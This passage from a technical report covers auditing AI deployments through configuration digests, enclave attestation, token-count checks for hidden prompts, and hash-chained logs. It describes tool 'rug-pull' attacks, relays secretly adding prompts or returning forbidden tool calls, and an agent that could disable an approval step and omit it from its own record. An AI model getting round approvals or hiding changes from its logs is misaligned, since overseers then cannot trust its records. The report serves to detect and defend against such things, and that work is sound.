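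In the broader test, Quessadda-Vial ran 27 scenarios on the same three frameworks. Some included deliberate errors that the software had to report, such as a missing part or a configuration that had drifted from its record. All 27 eventually gave the expected results. However, Quessadda-Vial also defined the model, the scenarios and the expected results, and changed the model's rules because of two early mismatches. Quessadda-Vial therefore presents the tests as evidence that the program follows its specification. They don't show that it would find an undeclared component in a system someone else had built.

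Software can fill in some of the list of parts by reading a system's structure directly. In the tests of CrewAI, one of the three frameworks, a programmer had to supply part of the structure by hand because the system determines it only while running. An auditor would want those entries marked, since they come from the programmer rather than from reading the system directly. ACM does not yet cover long-term memory or the standard protocols that agents use to reach outside tools.

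The specification by Gertler and colleagues, which is still a proposal, covers the most components: the model and eight parts of the surrounding software, including memory, permissions and the checks on outputs. It also requires "a copy or hash" of all of them as they stand when a run begins. A digest made at release could miss later changes, because a user's settings or project instructions may alter the configuration before the first question.

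### Signed manifests for tools

Tools need special attention because a tool's description and the program behind it can change separately. Gertler and colleagues mention the "rug-pull" attack, in which a tool changes after somebody has vetted it but is still trusted. One defence, ETDI, stores the version and hash of each approved definition and requires new approval if either changes. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, accept that this protects the definition but show that it can miss a change in what the tool does.

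Two published releases of a Git tool had the same relevant description, so a digest of that description would have matched across them, but they behaved differently. In all three paired runs, the older release misread an argument as a command option and created a file, while the newer one rejected the request. With DBHub, a database tool, version 0.22.2 changed the database even in read-only mode, and version 0.22.6 refused the identical request in all five runs.

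Hashing the program as well catches such replacements, but may not be enough. In another of Kim and Kang's tests, a model wrote a request for a task list in one session, and a reconnection sent the request to a different session. The digests of the description and the request stayed the same, but the tool returned a task from the other session's list. A tool's manifest therefore needs to cover the tool's code, its settings, and the account or session it serves.

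Kim and Kang's system gives each tool a signed credential that ties its description to a particular implementation. It checks the program and its settings again just before the tool acts. It can also approve a new version of the tool in advance if that version would have the same effect for the specific request.

They tested this on six requests that were waiting when a tool changed version. Three would still have produced private results under the new version. The other three omitted a setting, so the new version would have made their results public by default. Their system completed the three safe requests and blocked the others. Requiring the exact original version blocked all six, while approving the whole new release allowed all six and made three results public. The sample is very small, but it illustrates a general drawback of strict digest checks, which reject harmless updates along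 with harmful ones.

### What a matching digest leaves open

The main objection to digests is that they identify files but do not show what the model received. For example, a digest of xAI's published prompt file would probably have matched throughout the 16 hours in July 2025 when other code was adding old instructions to the Grok bot's prompt. A digest of an operator's prompt would also miss any text that the provider adds after the request leaves the operator's server.

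A digest also can't show that the list is complete. If the benefits operator forgot to list a second prompt for mobile users, every digest in its manifest would still match. Some fields record how an agent is meant to run, which may differ from how it does run. Quadri describes an agent whose definition includes human oversight but which runs without a person 90% of the time. Its definition, and therefore its digest, would be the same whether or not the oversight took place.

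The reliability of a digest also depends on who computes it. Gertler and colleagues point out that an agent that can switch off an approval step may be able to leave the change out of a record that its own software produces. An operator who wanted to mislead an auditor could hash the declared files and run others. A digest from the operator is therefore still the operator's own statement, but it is precise, so it is harder to get wrong by accident and easier to disprove later than a sentence such as "we use the approved prompt".

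### How attestation works

*Attestation* replaces the operator's word with a report signed by hardware. It depends on a *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts a program's memory and stops the machine's owner from interfering with the program. The report lists digests of the software the enclave loaded.

The measuring begins when the machine starts. Each stage of start-up hashes the next one before passing control to it, and the hardware adds the result to a special register. With R for the register's value and s for the next piece of software, a typical rule is

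R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(s))

The register starts from a fixed value, and no command can set it to a chosen value. Software that loads later can add to the record but can't erase what came before it. Changing an early component changes every later value of that register.

A secure chip then signs the registers with a private key that nobody can extract from it. The chip's maker vouches for that key, so for this step the verifier has to trust the maker instead of the operator.

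Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* explains what a verifier does with such a report. Cohere, an AI company, offers a service that runs models inside enclaves. A small program on the customer's side carries out five steps before it sends any request:

1. It fetches the service's encryption key together with the attestation evidence.
2. It checks that the evidence is genuine. On AMD machines it checks the report against AMD's certificates, and NVIDIA's own service checks the graphics processor. On Intel machines it checks a token that Intel has signed.
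3. It checks that the hardware is genuine and that the measured software matches approved values.
4. It checks that the encryption key belongs to the enclave described in the evidence.
5. It checks that the evidence is fresh.

If any check fails, the program refuses to connect and sends nothing.

The fourth step stops a provider from showing a genuine report from a clean machine while sending the customer's request to another one, and the fifth stops it from replaying an old report. On AMD machines, the customer's program sends a new random number each time it fetches the key, and the evidence must include that number. Intel's tokens expire after a few minutes instead. Cohere also shows a green shield in its app, but warns customers not to rely on it because the shield isn't tied to their own connection.

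The measurements cover the firmware, the operating system, the containers that may run and the software that runs the model, but a customer still needs to know what the approved values represent. Cohere publishes its policies for the AMD machines in a public log, so customers can at least see which values it approved. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stronger method, the *reproducible build*, in which anyone who compiles the same source in the same way gets an identical file. An auditor could then read the code, build it herself and compare the digest with the signed one.

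### What attestation misses

A start-up report covers what the machine loaded at start-up. If a measured program later fetches instructions from a database, those instructions can change without changing the report. A start-up report might or might not have revealed Grok's July update. If the code that appended the old instructions had been part of a measured file, the measurement would have changed that night and a strict verifier would have refused to connect. If the program had fetched the instructions after starting, the report would not have revealed the change. Even in the first case, a hurried reviewer could have approved the new measurement.

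An operator can narrow this gap by having the measured program hash whatever it fetches and reject anything that isn't in the manifest. The auditor would then need to read that program once instead of checking every later instruction. Gertler and colleagues want start-up attestation to identify both the system's initial state and the program that keeps the record. They also want this information compared regularly with what is running.

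The boundaries of the enclave matter just as much. Cohere's list of measured items does not include prompts. If the benefits operator used Cohere's service, its own server would presumably add the system prompt to the claimant's question before sending both to Cohere. Cohere's check would protect the operator against a tampered machine at Cohere, but a claimant would learn nothing from it about the operator's server. The auditor would need a second attestation from the operator, or a visit to its machines, to check that server. Neither would cover a tool that runs on another company's computer.

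The hardware can also fail. Researchers have broken into enclaves by several routes, including side channels, which leak secrets through signals such as timing. Because the report includes the firmware's version, a verifier can refuse machines with a known weakness. Cohere treats out-of-date firmware on Intel machines as only a warning and leaves customers to judge whether the listed security problems matter to them.

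### Benchmarks inside protected hardware

Attestation can also connect an evaluation to the system that people later use. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype for a model provider and an auditor who don't trust each other. The provider wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor wants to hide her test questions so the provider can't prepare the model for them.

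An enclave can first make a smaller version of the model by quantising it, which means storing its weights less precisely. It hashes both versions and signs a statement linking the two digests. The provider and the auditor then check a second enclave's report and send that enclave the encrypted model, test program and questions. It runs the test and releases one overall result. It also signs a statement linking this result to the digests of the model, program and questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.

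Finally, a user connects to another enclave, which loads the model and stops if the digest of the weights doesn't match the one in the log. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the model, the user's prompt, the answer and the test result. Every session starts in a fresh enclave with cleared memory and no permanent storage, so no memory can persist inside the enclave between sessions.

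The statement attached to each answer is the most useful part for checking prompts. A claimant who received one could hash his question and see whether anyone had added text before it reached the enclave. But the benefits assistant legitimately adds a system prompt, and the protocol has no separate place for one. The assistant's operator would need to add the prompt's digest to the statement, and the evaluation would have to use the same prompt.

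Schnabl and colleagues tried the method on a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, with 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, summarisation, and harmful responses to toxic messages. They ran the model in an Amazon enclave, on ordinary processors (CPUs), and on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for such models:

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Correct on general knowledge |
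|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary CPU, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary CPU, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| GPU, unquantised model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave roughly doubles the cost, from $2.61 to $5.80, because the protected set-up needs a larger machine for the same number of working cores. Most of the expense comes from giving up the GPU. By Schnabl and colleagues' prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU. Their summary gives a 21.7-fold cost over GPU inference, but that is for the ordinary CPU without the enclave. At 1.84 tokens per second, a 300-token answer would take nearly three minutes.

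With 500 questions, chance alone could explain the differences in the accuracy column among the three CPU runs. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap of 7.5 percentage points between the enclave and the GPU, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to the quantised weights and a difference in context size. Their design lets a provider test the smaller, quantised model and then serve the full one. The signed link proves that one came from the other, but not that they behave alike. In this report's terms, the evaluated and served configurations differ, even though every signature is valid.

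The prototype's overhead is probably not a good guide to the overhead of attestation now. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version on GPUs with built-in protection might reduce it to about five times, and Cohere's service uses such GPUs. But in 2025 the protection did not extend across several GPUs at once, which would exclude the largest models.

The need to trust the hardware maker is harder to remove. In the prototype, Amazon supplies both the enclave and the signature. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which signature to trust. But this puts the weights and test questions in more enclaves, and a breach of any one would expose both.

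### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* could, in principle, remove the need to trust a hardware maker. It lets someone prove that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. A provider would first publish salted commitments to its weights w and its system prompt s. With each answer y to a question x, it would prove that it knows a w and an s that match the commitments, and that running w on s followed by x gives y.

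The proof would answer the objection to digests more fully than attestation does. It covers the calculation that produced the answer, so it would fail if instructions fetched at run time had entered the model's input. The auditor would still need to read the committed prompt, and results from an outside tool would need separate evidence.

The obstacle is speed. Schnabl and colleagues dismiss zkML, which produces such proofs for machine-learning models, as "orders of magnitude slower" than their own method. They made this remark in 2025 and give no measurement. But their enclave was already about 100 times slower than a GPU, so if zkML is orders of magnitude slower still, it would be too slow for a public advice service.

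Proofs of narrower claims may become available sooner. Aegis, a 2026 design for governing AI agents, uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a system enforced a stated policy. Quadri reports a claimed median of 238 milliseconds to verify an Aegis proof. That would be fast enough for many uses, but producing a proof usually takes far longer than checking one. Proving that a policy was enforced is also much less work than proving that a particular model read a particular prompt.

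## Token counts as a check for added text

Digests and attestation only work if the operator or provider sets them up in advance. A much easier check uses the input-token count that most APIs return with every answer. Providers normally count the whole request, including any text added after the operator's own prompt. A digest of the prompt file would miss such an addition, but the token count should still be higher than expected from the declared content.

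### The unexplained remainder

Suppose a service reports T(x) input tokens for a message x. The auditor subtracts everything she can account for:

R(x) = T(x) − u(x) − s − d − h

Here u(x) is the number of tokens in the user's message, s in the declared system prompt, d in the tool definitions and h in the template overhead. R(x) is the *unexplained remainder*, which is zero if the declaration is complete and everyone counts tokens the same way.

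For the benefits assistant, the declared parts add up to 412 + 230 + 12 = 654 tokens. The auditor sends three messages of different lengths, and the operator passes on the counts it received:

| Message | Expected total | Reported total | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 674 | 1,254 | 580 |
| 220 | 874 | 1,454 | 580 |
| 1,020 | 1,674 | 2,254 | 580 |

She can also fit a straight line, T = a + b·u, through the three points. The slope b is 1, because 200 more message tokens raise the count by 200, and another 800 raise it by 800. The intercept a is 1,234, which is 580 more than the declared 654. Something seems to add the same 580 tokens whatever the claimant writes, and that is longer than the whole declared system prompt. The count shows only the size of the added text, so it could be a second prompt, a third tool or a set of saved notes.

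Before accusing anyone, the auditor should subtract any added tokens that the provider documents. If the assistant ran on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's automatic prompt for tool use would account for 286 of the 580 tokens, leaving 294 unexplained.

A slope of 2 would mean that the service counts each word of the message twice. The operator's software may repeat the message at the end of the prompt, or the count may cover two runs of the model, one to request a tool call and one to write the answer. The auditor therefore needs a separate count for each run, and the count for the first run is the simplest to use.

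A slope slightly above or below 1 more likely comes from a difference in tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. If the service's tokenizer produces 10% more tokens than the auditor's, the slope will be 1.1 and the declared 654 tokens will count as about 719, a surplus of 65 tokens without any hidden text. A line that rises normally and then goes flat suggests that the software truncates long messages.

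The remainder may also vary between messages of the same length. If a question about housing left 1,300 tokens unexplained and an equally long one about pensions left 580, the likely cause would be a retrieved passage or an instruction that applies only to housing. If the count changed when she repeated a message, different servers might be using different prompts. Three messages are too few to separate these cases. If only the longest message had been about housing, a retrieved passage would have looked like a steeper slope, so she should vary length and topic independently.

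The check can detect a single added token with the right tokenizer, but an approximate tokenizer introduces an error that grows with the length of the input. A 2% error is about 13 tokens on a 674-token request but 660 tokens on a 33,000-token request, which would hide the benefits assistant's whole surplus. Short messages are therefore best for finding fixed additions.

### Small surpluses on OpenRouter

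Wang, Zhao and colleagues used token counts to look for hidden prompts on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models through one interface. Their paper, *AgentProv* (2026), mainly proposes a behavioural test of which model a service runs, and they wanted to find where hidden prompts might have misled such tests.

OpenRouter listed 358 endpoints, each offering one model. The team could match 127 of them to a published tokenizer and work out the correct template for 84. They scanned the 75 that offered open-weight chat models, sending each endpoint four messages, three times each: an empty message, a single character, a single character with an empty system prompt, and a 20-token text. They then compared the token counts each endpoint reported with the counts from the model's official chat template.

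On the two realistic messages, the single character and the 20-token text, 44% of the endpoints deviated from the official template. It would be easy to read this as 33 hidden prompts, but the figure also includes endpoints that reported too few tokens, gave different counts for identical calls, or followed no simple pattern. Only nine had a constant surplus:

| Model | Extra tokens |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25 |
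| Mixtral-8x22B | 12 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 7 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 6 |
| Five others | 1 each |

Wang and colleagues say that all nine endpoints have hidden prompts. That claim is too strong for the five with one extra token, where a stray marker or line break is a more likely explanation. They estimate that "You are a helpful assistant." takes about five tokens, so the endpoints with six or seven extra tokens could be adding a sentence of that kind.

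Even the 25 tokens may not come from a hidden prompt. The official templates of newer Llama models insert lines that give the knowledge cutoff and today's date. Wang and colleagues removed these lines from their expected counts because a host may legitimately leave them out. A host that kept them would therefore show a surplus while following the official template exactly, and the scan can't distinguish that surplus from one caused by a hidden prompt.

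The scan also provides little evidence about slopes, because its longest message had only 20 tokens. At that length, a tokenizer that produced 2% more tokens would add less than half a token.

### Large surpluses at relays

Anyone can run an open model's tokenizer, but a closed model's may not be public. An auditor checking a reseller can work without one by sending the same request to the reseller and to the developer's own API, then subtracting the developer's token count from the reseller's. The message, the declared prompt and the template cancel out. Anything the developer adds to every request also cancels out, so this comparison could not have revealed OpenAI's hidden prompt for GPT-5.

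For *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), Wu, Zhao and colleagues used this method in October 2026 on 20 relays, which are services that forward requests to other companies' models. The relays sold access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, and the other ten charged the same or more. Wu and colleagues chose the relays by price, payment method and ease of access, so the results don't show how common these problems are among relays generally.

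Five relays reported about 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. For one question to Astra, the official API reported 36 tokens, two relays reported 4,416, and a third reported 4,418. All three relays listed 4,224 of these tokens as cached, meaning the provider had saved its processing of an identical opening passage and charged less to reuse it. A long instruction at the start of every request would produce this pattern. The largest surplus, about 59,500 tokens on Claude Opus 5, was also mostly cached and came from a relay whose answers suggested that it wrapped each request in coding-assistant software.

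Cached tokens are easy to miss in Anthropic's request format, which lists them in separate fields that the auditor has to add to the main input count. The format that OpenAI made common already includes them in that count. If the auditor forgets to add them, she will miss most of a long hidden prompt, because providers cache fixed opening passages.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the surpluses reflect either hidden input or altered accounting, but they can't tell which. The smaller discrepancies they found justify this caution. On Opus, two relays had median surpluses of 274 and 734 tokens, but three others reported 97, 275 and 355 tokens fewer than the official API. Adding text can't lower a count, so those three must have counted differently or removed something. If the benefits assistant used a relay, a surplus of 580 tokens would be similar in size to these discrepancies, so the auditor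 would have to rely more on the surplus being exactly 580 every time.

The extra tokens did not always come with worse answers. One relay reported about 4,200 extra tokens on Astra in the study's second round, but its Astra answers did not detectably differ from the official API's. All five relays with large surpluses, including this one, did differ from the official API on knowledge questions for at least one model in both rounds.

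The study also found that some relays returned tool calls the request had not allowed, which token counts would probably have missed. In the first round, Wu and colleagues offered the model a dummy tool but instructed the API not to allow tool calls. Four relays returned calls to it anyway, 30 in all, 24 of them from one relay. A fifth returned two web-search calls although the request had offered no tools. The official APIs never returned such calls, and no relay did in the second round, 11 to 18 days later. The relay might have changed the permission, the model's host might have ignored it, or the relay might have garbled the response while translating it. A permission can be a single setting outside the text, so changing it need not add any tokens.

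### Undeclared text in a memory benchmark

Undeclared text can get into an evaluation as easily as into a public service. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) re-examined tests of a system that retrieves old conversations and passes them to a language model. The tests used the 500 questions of LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of memory for past chats. The best-scoring version of the system used Claude Opus 5 through Claude Code, with Claude Code's built-in tools switched off.

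Session records showed that even with the built-in tools switched off, every call carried 59,000 to 62,000 characters of the operator's own material, including a global instruction file and an index of saved memories. Each call also offered the model 122 tools from 17 servers, including two for web search. The model called none of them in 1,000 scored answers, and the recorded text never named the benchmark. But Chanhnourack had not kept the complete requests and did not measure how the extra text affected the score. At the usual estimate of four characters per token, the extra text came to about 15,000 tokens per call, so even a crude token check would probably have revealed it.

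For a later run with a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, Chanhnourack used an isolated client, a copy of OpenAI's Codex program with no operator instructions, memory, plugins or tool servers. The program required one instruction, so Chanhnourack wrote and disclosed a 66-character line telling the model to use only the supplied conversations. Chanhnourack captured the outgoing request for 15 questions using an offline copy of the client. The live requests were not recorded, so the token count was an important part of the evidence for them.

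The first version of the token check fitted the reported token count to the prompt's length. It allowed an error of about 4,000 tokens either way, on prompts that averaged about 33,000. It would have caught the operator's 15,000 tokens of instructions and notes but missed the benefits assistant's 580 tokens, or even an addition six times as large. It also raised a false alarm in a second run because one prompt had unusually many tokens for its length.

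Chanhnourack then replaced the fit with an exact count. On all 500 calls, the reported number equalled the tokens in the prompt, plus those in the disclosed line, plus 688. The same constant appeared on all 494 new calls of the second run. This also confirmed the choice of tokenizer, since a wrong one could hardly have given the same remainder for 500 different texts. With an older OpenAI tokenizer, the remainder took 318 different values across a range of 1,215 tokens.

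This is strong evidence that nothing was adding text, such as passages from a hidden search, to only some of the questions. It is no evidence against a fixed instruction added to every question, because nobody outside OpenAI can see what the 688 tokens contain. They may be only markers and standard settings, but the benefits assistant's entire system prompt would easily fit within them.

### Why the count may mislead

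The most serious objection to this method is that the provider reports the count. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that providers hide the model, the tokenizer and the calculation, so an audit of token counts can only check whether a provider's reports are consistent with each other. A provider that wanted to conceal an instruction could leave it out of the count and lose only the payment for those tokens. It might also leave out added text honestly, because customers shouldn't pay for text they didn't request. A remainder of zero is therefore weak evidence that the provider added nothing.

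A positive remainder is harder to dismiss because it needs an explanation, but the cause may be how tokens are billed rather than extra text in the model's input. A service could add a fixed number of tokens to each request as a fee, or count the text that a separate filter reads. The benefits operator might also have copied the wrong figure from its records.

Token counts also can't detect a replacement of equal length, such as cutting 30 tokens from a tool definition and adding a 30-token instruction elsewhere. They work well together with digests, because digests detect substitutions in the declared parts and token counts detect additions outside them.

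Account balances can show whether a relay charged for the tokens it reported, but they may not independently confirm the token counts. Wu and colleagues recorded the balance before and after their tests at the six relays that made it available. They multiplied the number of tokens in each category by its listed price and compared the total with the money deducted. The two amounts agreed to the cent at all six relays. Only one of the six was among the five relays with large token surpluses. Its calculated cost was $1.20107 and it deducted $1.2011, so it did charge for the extra tokens.

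That doesn't prove the text existed, because the relay controls the balance as well as the count. The prices are weak evidence that it did. The relay charged $1.50 per million ordinary input tokens for Astra and $0.15 per million cached ones. The surplus tokens raised the input cost of the 36-token question from about $0.00005 to $0.0009, roughly 17 times as much. If the relay had invented them to raise the bill, it could have charged about seven times more by reporting them all as ordinary input. It therefore seems more likely that the text was real and the provider had cached it.

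Bills can also be wrong when the token counts look normal. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared the bills of ten gateways (another name for relays) with the official API's. For GPT-4o, the gateways' total input token counts were all within about 2.4% of the official count, with no surpluses like those Wu and colleagues found. Yet one gateway charged 7.6% more than its own reported usage and published prices implied, and another charged 62.8% more ($11.09 instead of $6.81). An auditor who estimated token counts from the second bill would have inferred much more text than the gateway reported.

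### The context limit as a second measurement

Hidden text takes up room in the context window, so it should also shorten the longest message a user can send. Suppose the benefits assistant's model accepts 128,000 tokens, ignoring the space it needs for an answer. With 654 declared tokens, the longest message should be 127,346 tokens, or 126,766 if another 580 tokens are hidden. The auditor can build a long message by repeating a word she knows is a single token. If she halves the range of possible lengths after each attempt, she needs about 17 requests to find the exact limit.

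Measuring the longest message the system accepts doesn't rely on the reported token count, so it would still expose a provider that falsified only that count. But the software may check the length before adding the hidden text or reserve an unknown amount of space for the answer, and the operator may set a lower limit on messages. Comparing the limit with that of a trusted copy of the system would remove some of these uncertainties.

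The test fails altogether if the service cuts long inputs without returning an error. Lin and colleagues looked for such cutting at their ten gateways with a 25-turn conversation. They gave the model an identity and a user's preference early on, changed the preference midway, and asked about both at turns 10, 24 and 25. The official GPT-4o passed every check in all five runs. Through one gateway, it passed in three of five runs at turn 10, one at turn 24 and two at turn 25. But the official GPT-4o-mini passed only once at turn 24 and twice at turn 25, so a model can fail these checks even when it receives the full input. The gateway may have cut the conversation or used a weaker model.

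### Hidden reasoning tokens

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and most large providers hide it. According to OpenAI's documentation, cited in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), this hidden text takes up space in the context window and customers pay for it as output. In the paper's example of a single call, the hidden text came to 2,624 tokens.

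Hidden reasoning doesn't affect the remainder on a first request, because providers count it as output. But the amount of reasoning depends on a setting, and the reported number of reasoning tokens is one of the few ways to see from outside what that setting does. When Wu and colleagues asked the official API to turn off reasoning in Claude Opus 5, it accepted the request but still reported 182 reasoning tokens. A declaration of "reasoning: off" copied from the request would have misdescribed the system that ran.

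Researchers have mostly studied these tokens as a billing problem, since a provider could invent them without the customer ever knowing. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for an outside auditor to check the number without reading the reasoning. The provider divides the hidden text into blocks and uses a program the auditor chooses to turn each token and each block into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents meaning. It hashes the embeddings, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one digest is left, which commits the provider to the whole sequence.

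The auditor then picks tokens at random. For each one, the provider supplies the embeddings and neighbouring digests needed to recompute the final digest. If the result doesn't match, the provider has changed something since it made the commitment. This check would not catch a provider that had padded the reasoning with junk before hashing it, so Sun and colleagues trained two small networks to judge whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer.

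In its developers' tests, CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts, but only 40.1% when 10% of the tokens were fake, so a provider that padded modestly would usually escape detection on any one answer. CoIn also needs the provider's cooperation, because the provider computes the embeddings. The hashing could in principle cover input tokens too, and a provider that committed to the whole input would find it harder to change its account of that input later. The relevance check would help little with input tokens, because a hidden instruction about housing benefit is relevant to a question about housing benefit.

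Auditors can do better with access to the model itself. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test for a trusted auditor who can use the provider's model. The auditor estimates how many tokens the model would need on average to produce a given text and compares this with the counts the provider reports. In the experiments, about 70 queries were enough to expose a provider that misreported. Customers normally have much less access than this, and the test relies on the auditor's model being the one customers reach.

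Hoque and colleagues examined three recent schemes for auditing token counts and found that a provider with ordinary commercial means could systematically inflate its counts under them. They propose tying the count to evidence the provider doesn't control, such as an attested machine, a cryptographic proof, or a third party that reruns the request.

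## Logs of what the model received

An auditor can learn from a token count that 580 extra tokens reached the model, but she needs the text to find out what they were. A log, a record that software writes while the system runs, can contain that text. A good log lets her work out the exact input of every call to the model and where each part of it came from. Running the model again on the same input may still produce a different answer, because models pick tokens at random.

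### What to record

For the man who asked about his housing support, an adequate log would contain these records:

| Record | Content in this case |
|---|---|
| Complete input of each call | Template, system prompt, tool definitions, his question and any other text |
| Tool calls and results | The values the model supplied and the figures the tool returned |
| Retrieved passages | None, if the declaration is correct |
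| Memory reads and writes | None, if the declaration is correct |
| Settings | Degree of randomness, maximum length, reasoning effort, permission to call tools |
| Model identifier | The name the operator requested and the name the provider returned |
| Times | The start and end of each call |
| Output | The model's answer, and the text the claimant saw if a filter changed it |

The most important thing to log is the model's complete input, so the software should write the entry after every component has added its text. A log of only the expected parts, such as the version of the prompt file and the user's message, would miss anything else that was added. For Grok in July 2025, such a log would have contained the published prompt and the posts on X, but not the old instructions that other code appended.

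The log should also record explicitly when there were no memory reads. If it has no field for memory, a reader can't tell whether the system read nothing from memory or the reads weren't logged.

Complete inputs take up a lot of space because each call repeats the conversation so far. If an agent makes 100 calls and each adds 500 tokens, the inputs total about 2.5 million tokens, of which only 50,000 are distinct. A log can store each piece of text once and refer to it by its digest.

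*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording the source and digest of each piece of text that enters the model's input, and the tool call that produced it. It also covers *compaction*, in which software shortens a long history, usually by summarising it. The log should list which instructions and identifiers each compaction kept or dropped, and point to the full transcript. Otherwise, when a model breaks a rule from early in the conversation, an auditor can't tell whether it disregarded the rule or never received it.

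These records take little storage or time to create. The paper cites a measurement of about 512 bytes and 48 microseconds per event for one kind of log. At that size, a run with 1,000 events needs about half a megabyte, plus storage for the text itself.

The operator also needs to log changes to the configuration. Gertler and colleagues propose recording the old and new values, who or what requested the change, who authorised it, how long it was in effect, and whether anyone reversed it. For the benefits assistant, such an entry would show when somebody added "Keep answers under 100 words", so the auditor would know which answers that instruction could have affected.

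### What the client, operator and provider can see

Software can record a request in three places. The *client* is the program on the user's device, such as a web page or an app. The *operator's server* usually assembles the request and sends it to the *provider*. Each has a different view of the text that the others add:

| Addition | Client | Operator's server | Provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's system prompt | No | Yes | Yes |
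| Passages or notes that the operator pastes in | No | Yes | Text only, perhaps not its source |
| Provider's automatic prompt | No | No | Yes |
| Conversation history that the provider stores | No | Perhaps only a reference number | Yes |
| Operator's filter on the answer | Final text only | Yes | No |
| Program behind an operator's tool | No | Yes | Definition and result only |

A coding agent, however, may assemble its whole prompt on the user's computer, so the client has access to most of what an operator's server would.

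None of the three can record everything. The provider has the final sequence of tokens but may not know whether a sentence came from the operator's prompt file or from a note about the claimant. The operator can explain where its text came from, but its log would not have included the verbosity setting that Willison found in GPT-5's API. An auditor therefore needs both logs and a way to match their entries, such as a shared request number.

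A relay between the operator and the provider can change a request after the operator has logged it. If the operator and the provider each computed a digest of the request, a mismatch would show that it had changed on the way. They would first have to agree on a common format for computing the digest, because a relay may translate requests from one company's format to another's, which would change the digest even if the text stayed the same.

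### Capturing an outgoing request

An operator can write each request to a file just before sending it. This is easy, but a software library may still alter the request after that point. To capture what actually leaves, an auditor can put a small recording program, called a *proxy*, between the operator's server and the provider:

1. She changes the provider's address in the operator's software so that requests go to the proxy.
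2. The proxy saves the exact content of each request and the time, but leaves out the secret key that identifies the account.
3. It forwards the request to the provider and saves the reply, including the token count and the provider's request number.
4. She compares the saved request with the declared configuration, field by field.

The connection to a provider is normally encrypted, but the proxy can read the request because the operator's software now addresses it to the proxy instead of the provider. If the address in the software cannot be changed, the auditor may have to make the software trust the proxy's security certificate, which some programs do not allow.

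The proxy can also return a prepared reply instead of forwarding the request. This avoids model fees and works without a network, but it reproduces only the calls that the prepared replies lead to. A real model might have requested a tool, whose result would have entered the next call. Auditors should capture live requests where they can, because nobody can recover them later, as Chanhnourack found with the memory benchmark.

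A captured request may also be incomplete if the provider stores part of the input. For example, it might contain only the claimant's latest message and the ID of a stored conversation. The auditor would then need to retrieve that conversation as it stood at the time of the call.

Evaluation software can do much of this recording automatically. Inspect is a widely used open-source program from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, the record of each model call has fields for the input messages, the available tools, the settings, the output, any retries and the time of completion. The record also shows whether the answer came from a cache, because a cached answer came from an earlier call, when the served configuration may have been different.

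Inspect has a separate field for the raw request, the data it sent to the provider. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that Inspect saves raw requests by default only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. In an evaluation with 500 questions, the auditor would have all the message lists but only a few raw requests. If the translation from messages to requests changed halfway through, the log might not show it. The `--log-model-api` option saves every raw request, and anyone who expects an audit should turn it on.

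With or without that option, Inspect saves the request IDs that several large providers return, except when it sends requests in batches. An auditor could use these IDs to ask the provider for its records of those requests.

Inspect also lets people edit a log after the run, for example to correct a scoring error. Its function for editing scores keeps the old score and can record the editor's name and reason. But the same software can open a log, change it in other ways and save it again, so the edit history helps honest researchers track corrections without proving that nobody changed the log. The evaluator could give the auditor a digest of the file as soon as the run ends, which the auditor could then use to detect any later edit.

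### Chaining the entries together

A digest of the finished file can't protect a log that is still growing. An *append-only* log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Access controls can enforce this rule, but an outsider would have to trust whoever runs them. A *hash chain* lets her check for herself, because each entry includes the digest of the one before. If eᵢ is the content of entry i and H is the hash function, the entry's digest is

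hᵢ = H(eᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

and the chain starts from a fixed value h₀. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a working prototype that stores the previous digest and the current one, both computed with SHA-256, in every entry. A short program recomputes the chain and reports how many entries it checked and where the first mismatch occurred.

Suppose entry 212 of the benefits operator's log records the new instruction about short answers, and somebody later deletes that entry. Entry 213 still contains the digest of entry 212, and that digest doesn't match entry 211, which now comes before it. Swapping two entries or changing a single word would also break the chain.

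A forger could repair the chain by recomputing every digest after the change, which an ordinary computer can do in a moment. To prevent this, someone outside the operator's control must hold a *checkpoint*, a copy of a recent digest. If the operator sent the auditor the digest of entry 500 on 31 March, nobody can later change any of the first 500 entries without producing a digest that differs from the auditor's copy. A forger could still rewrite or cut off anything after entry 500, so the operator should send checkpoints often.

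*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) publishes its checkpoints on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. Anyone can then check whether an operator has changed, deleted or reordered the entries. The paper lists completeness as a "non-goal". The recorder protects the events it receives but can't ensure that every event reaches it.

### Events that nobody recorded

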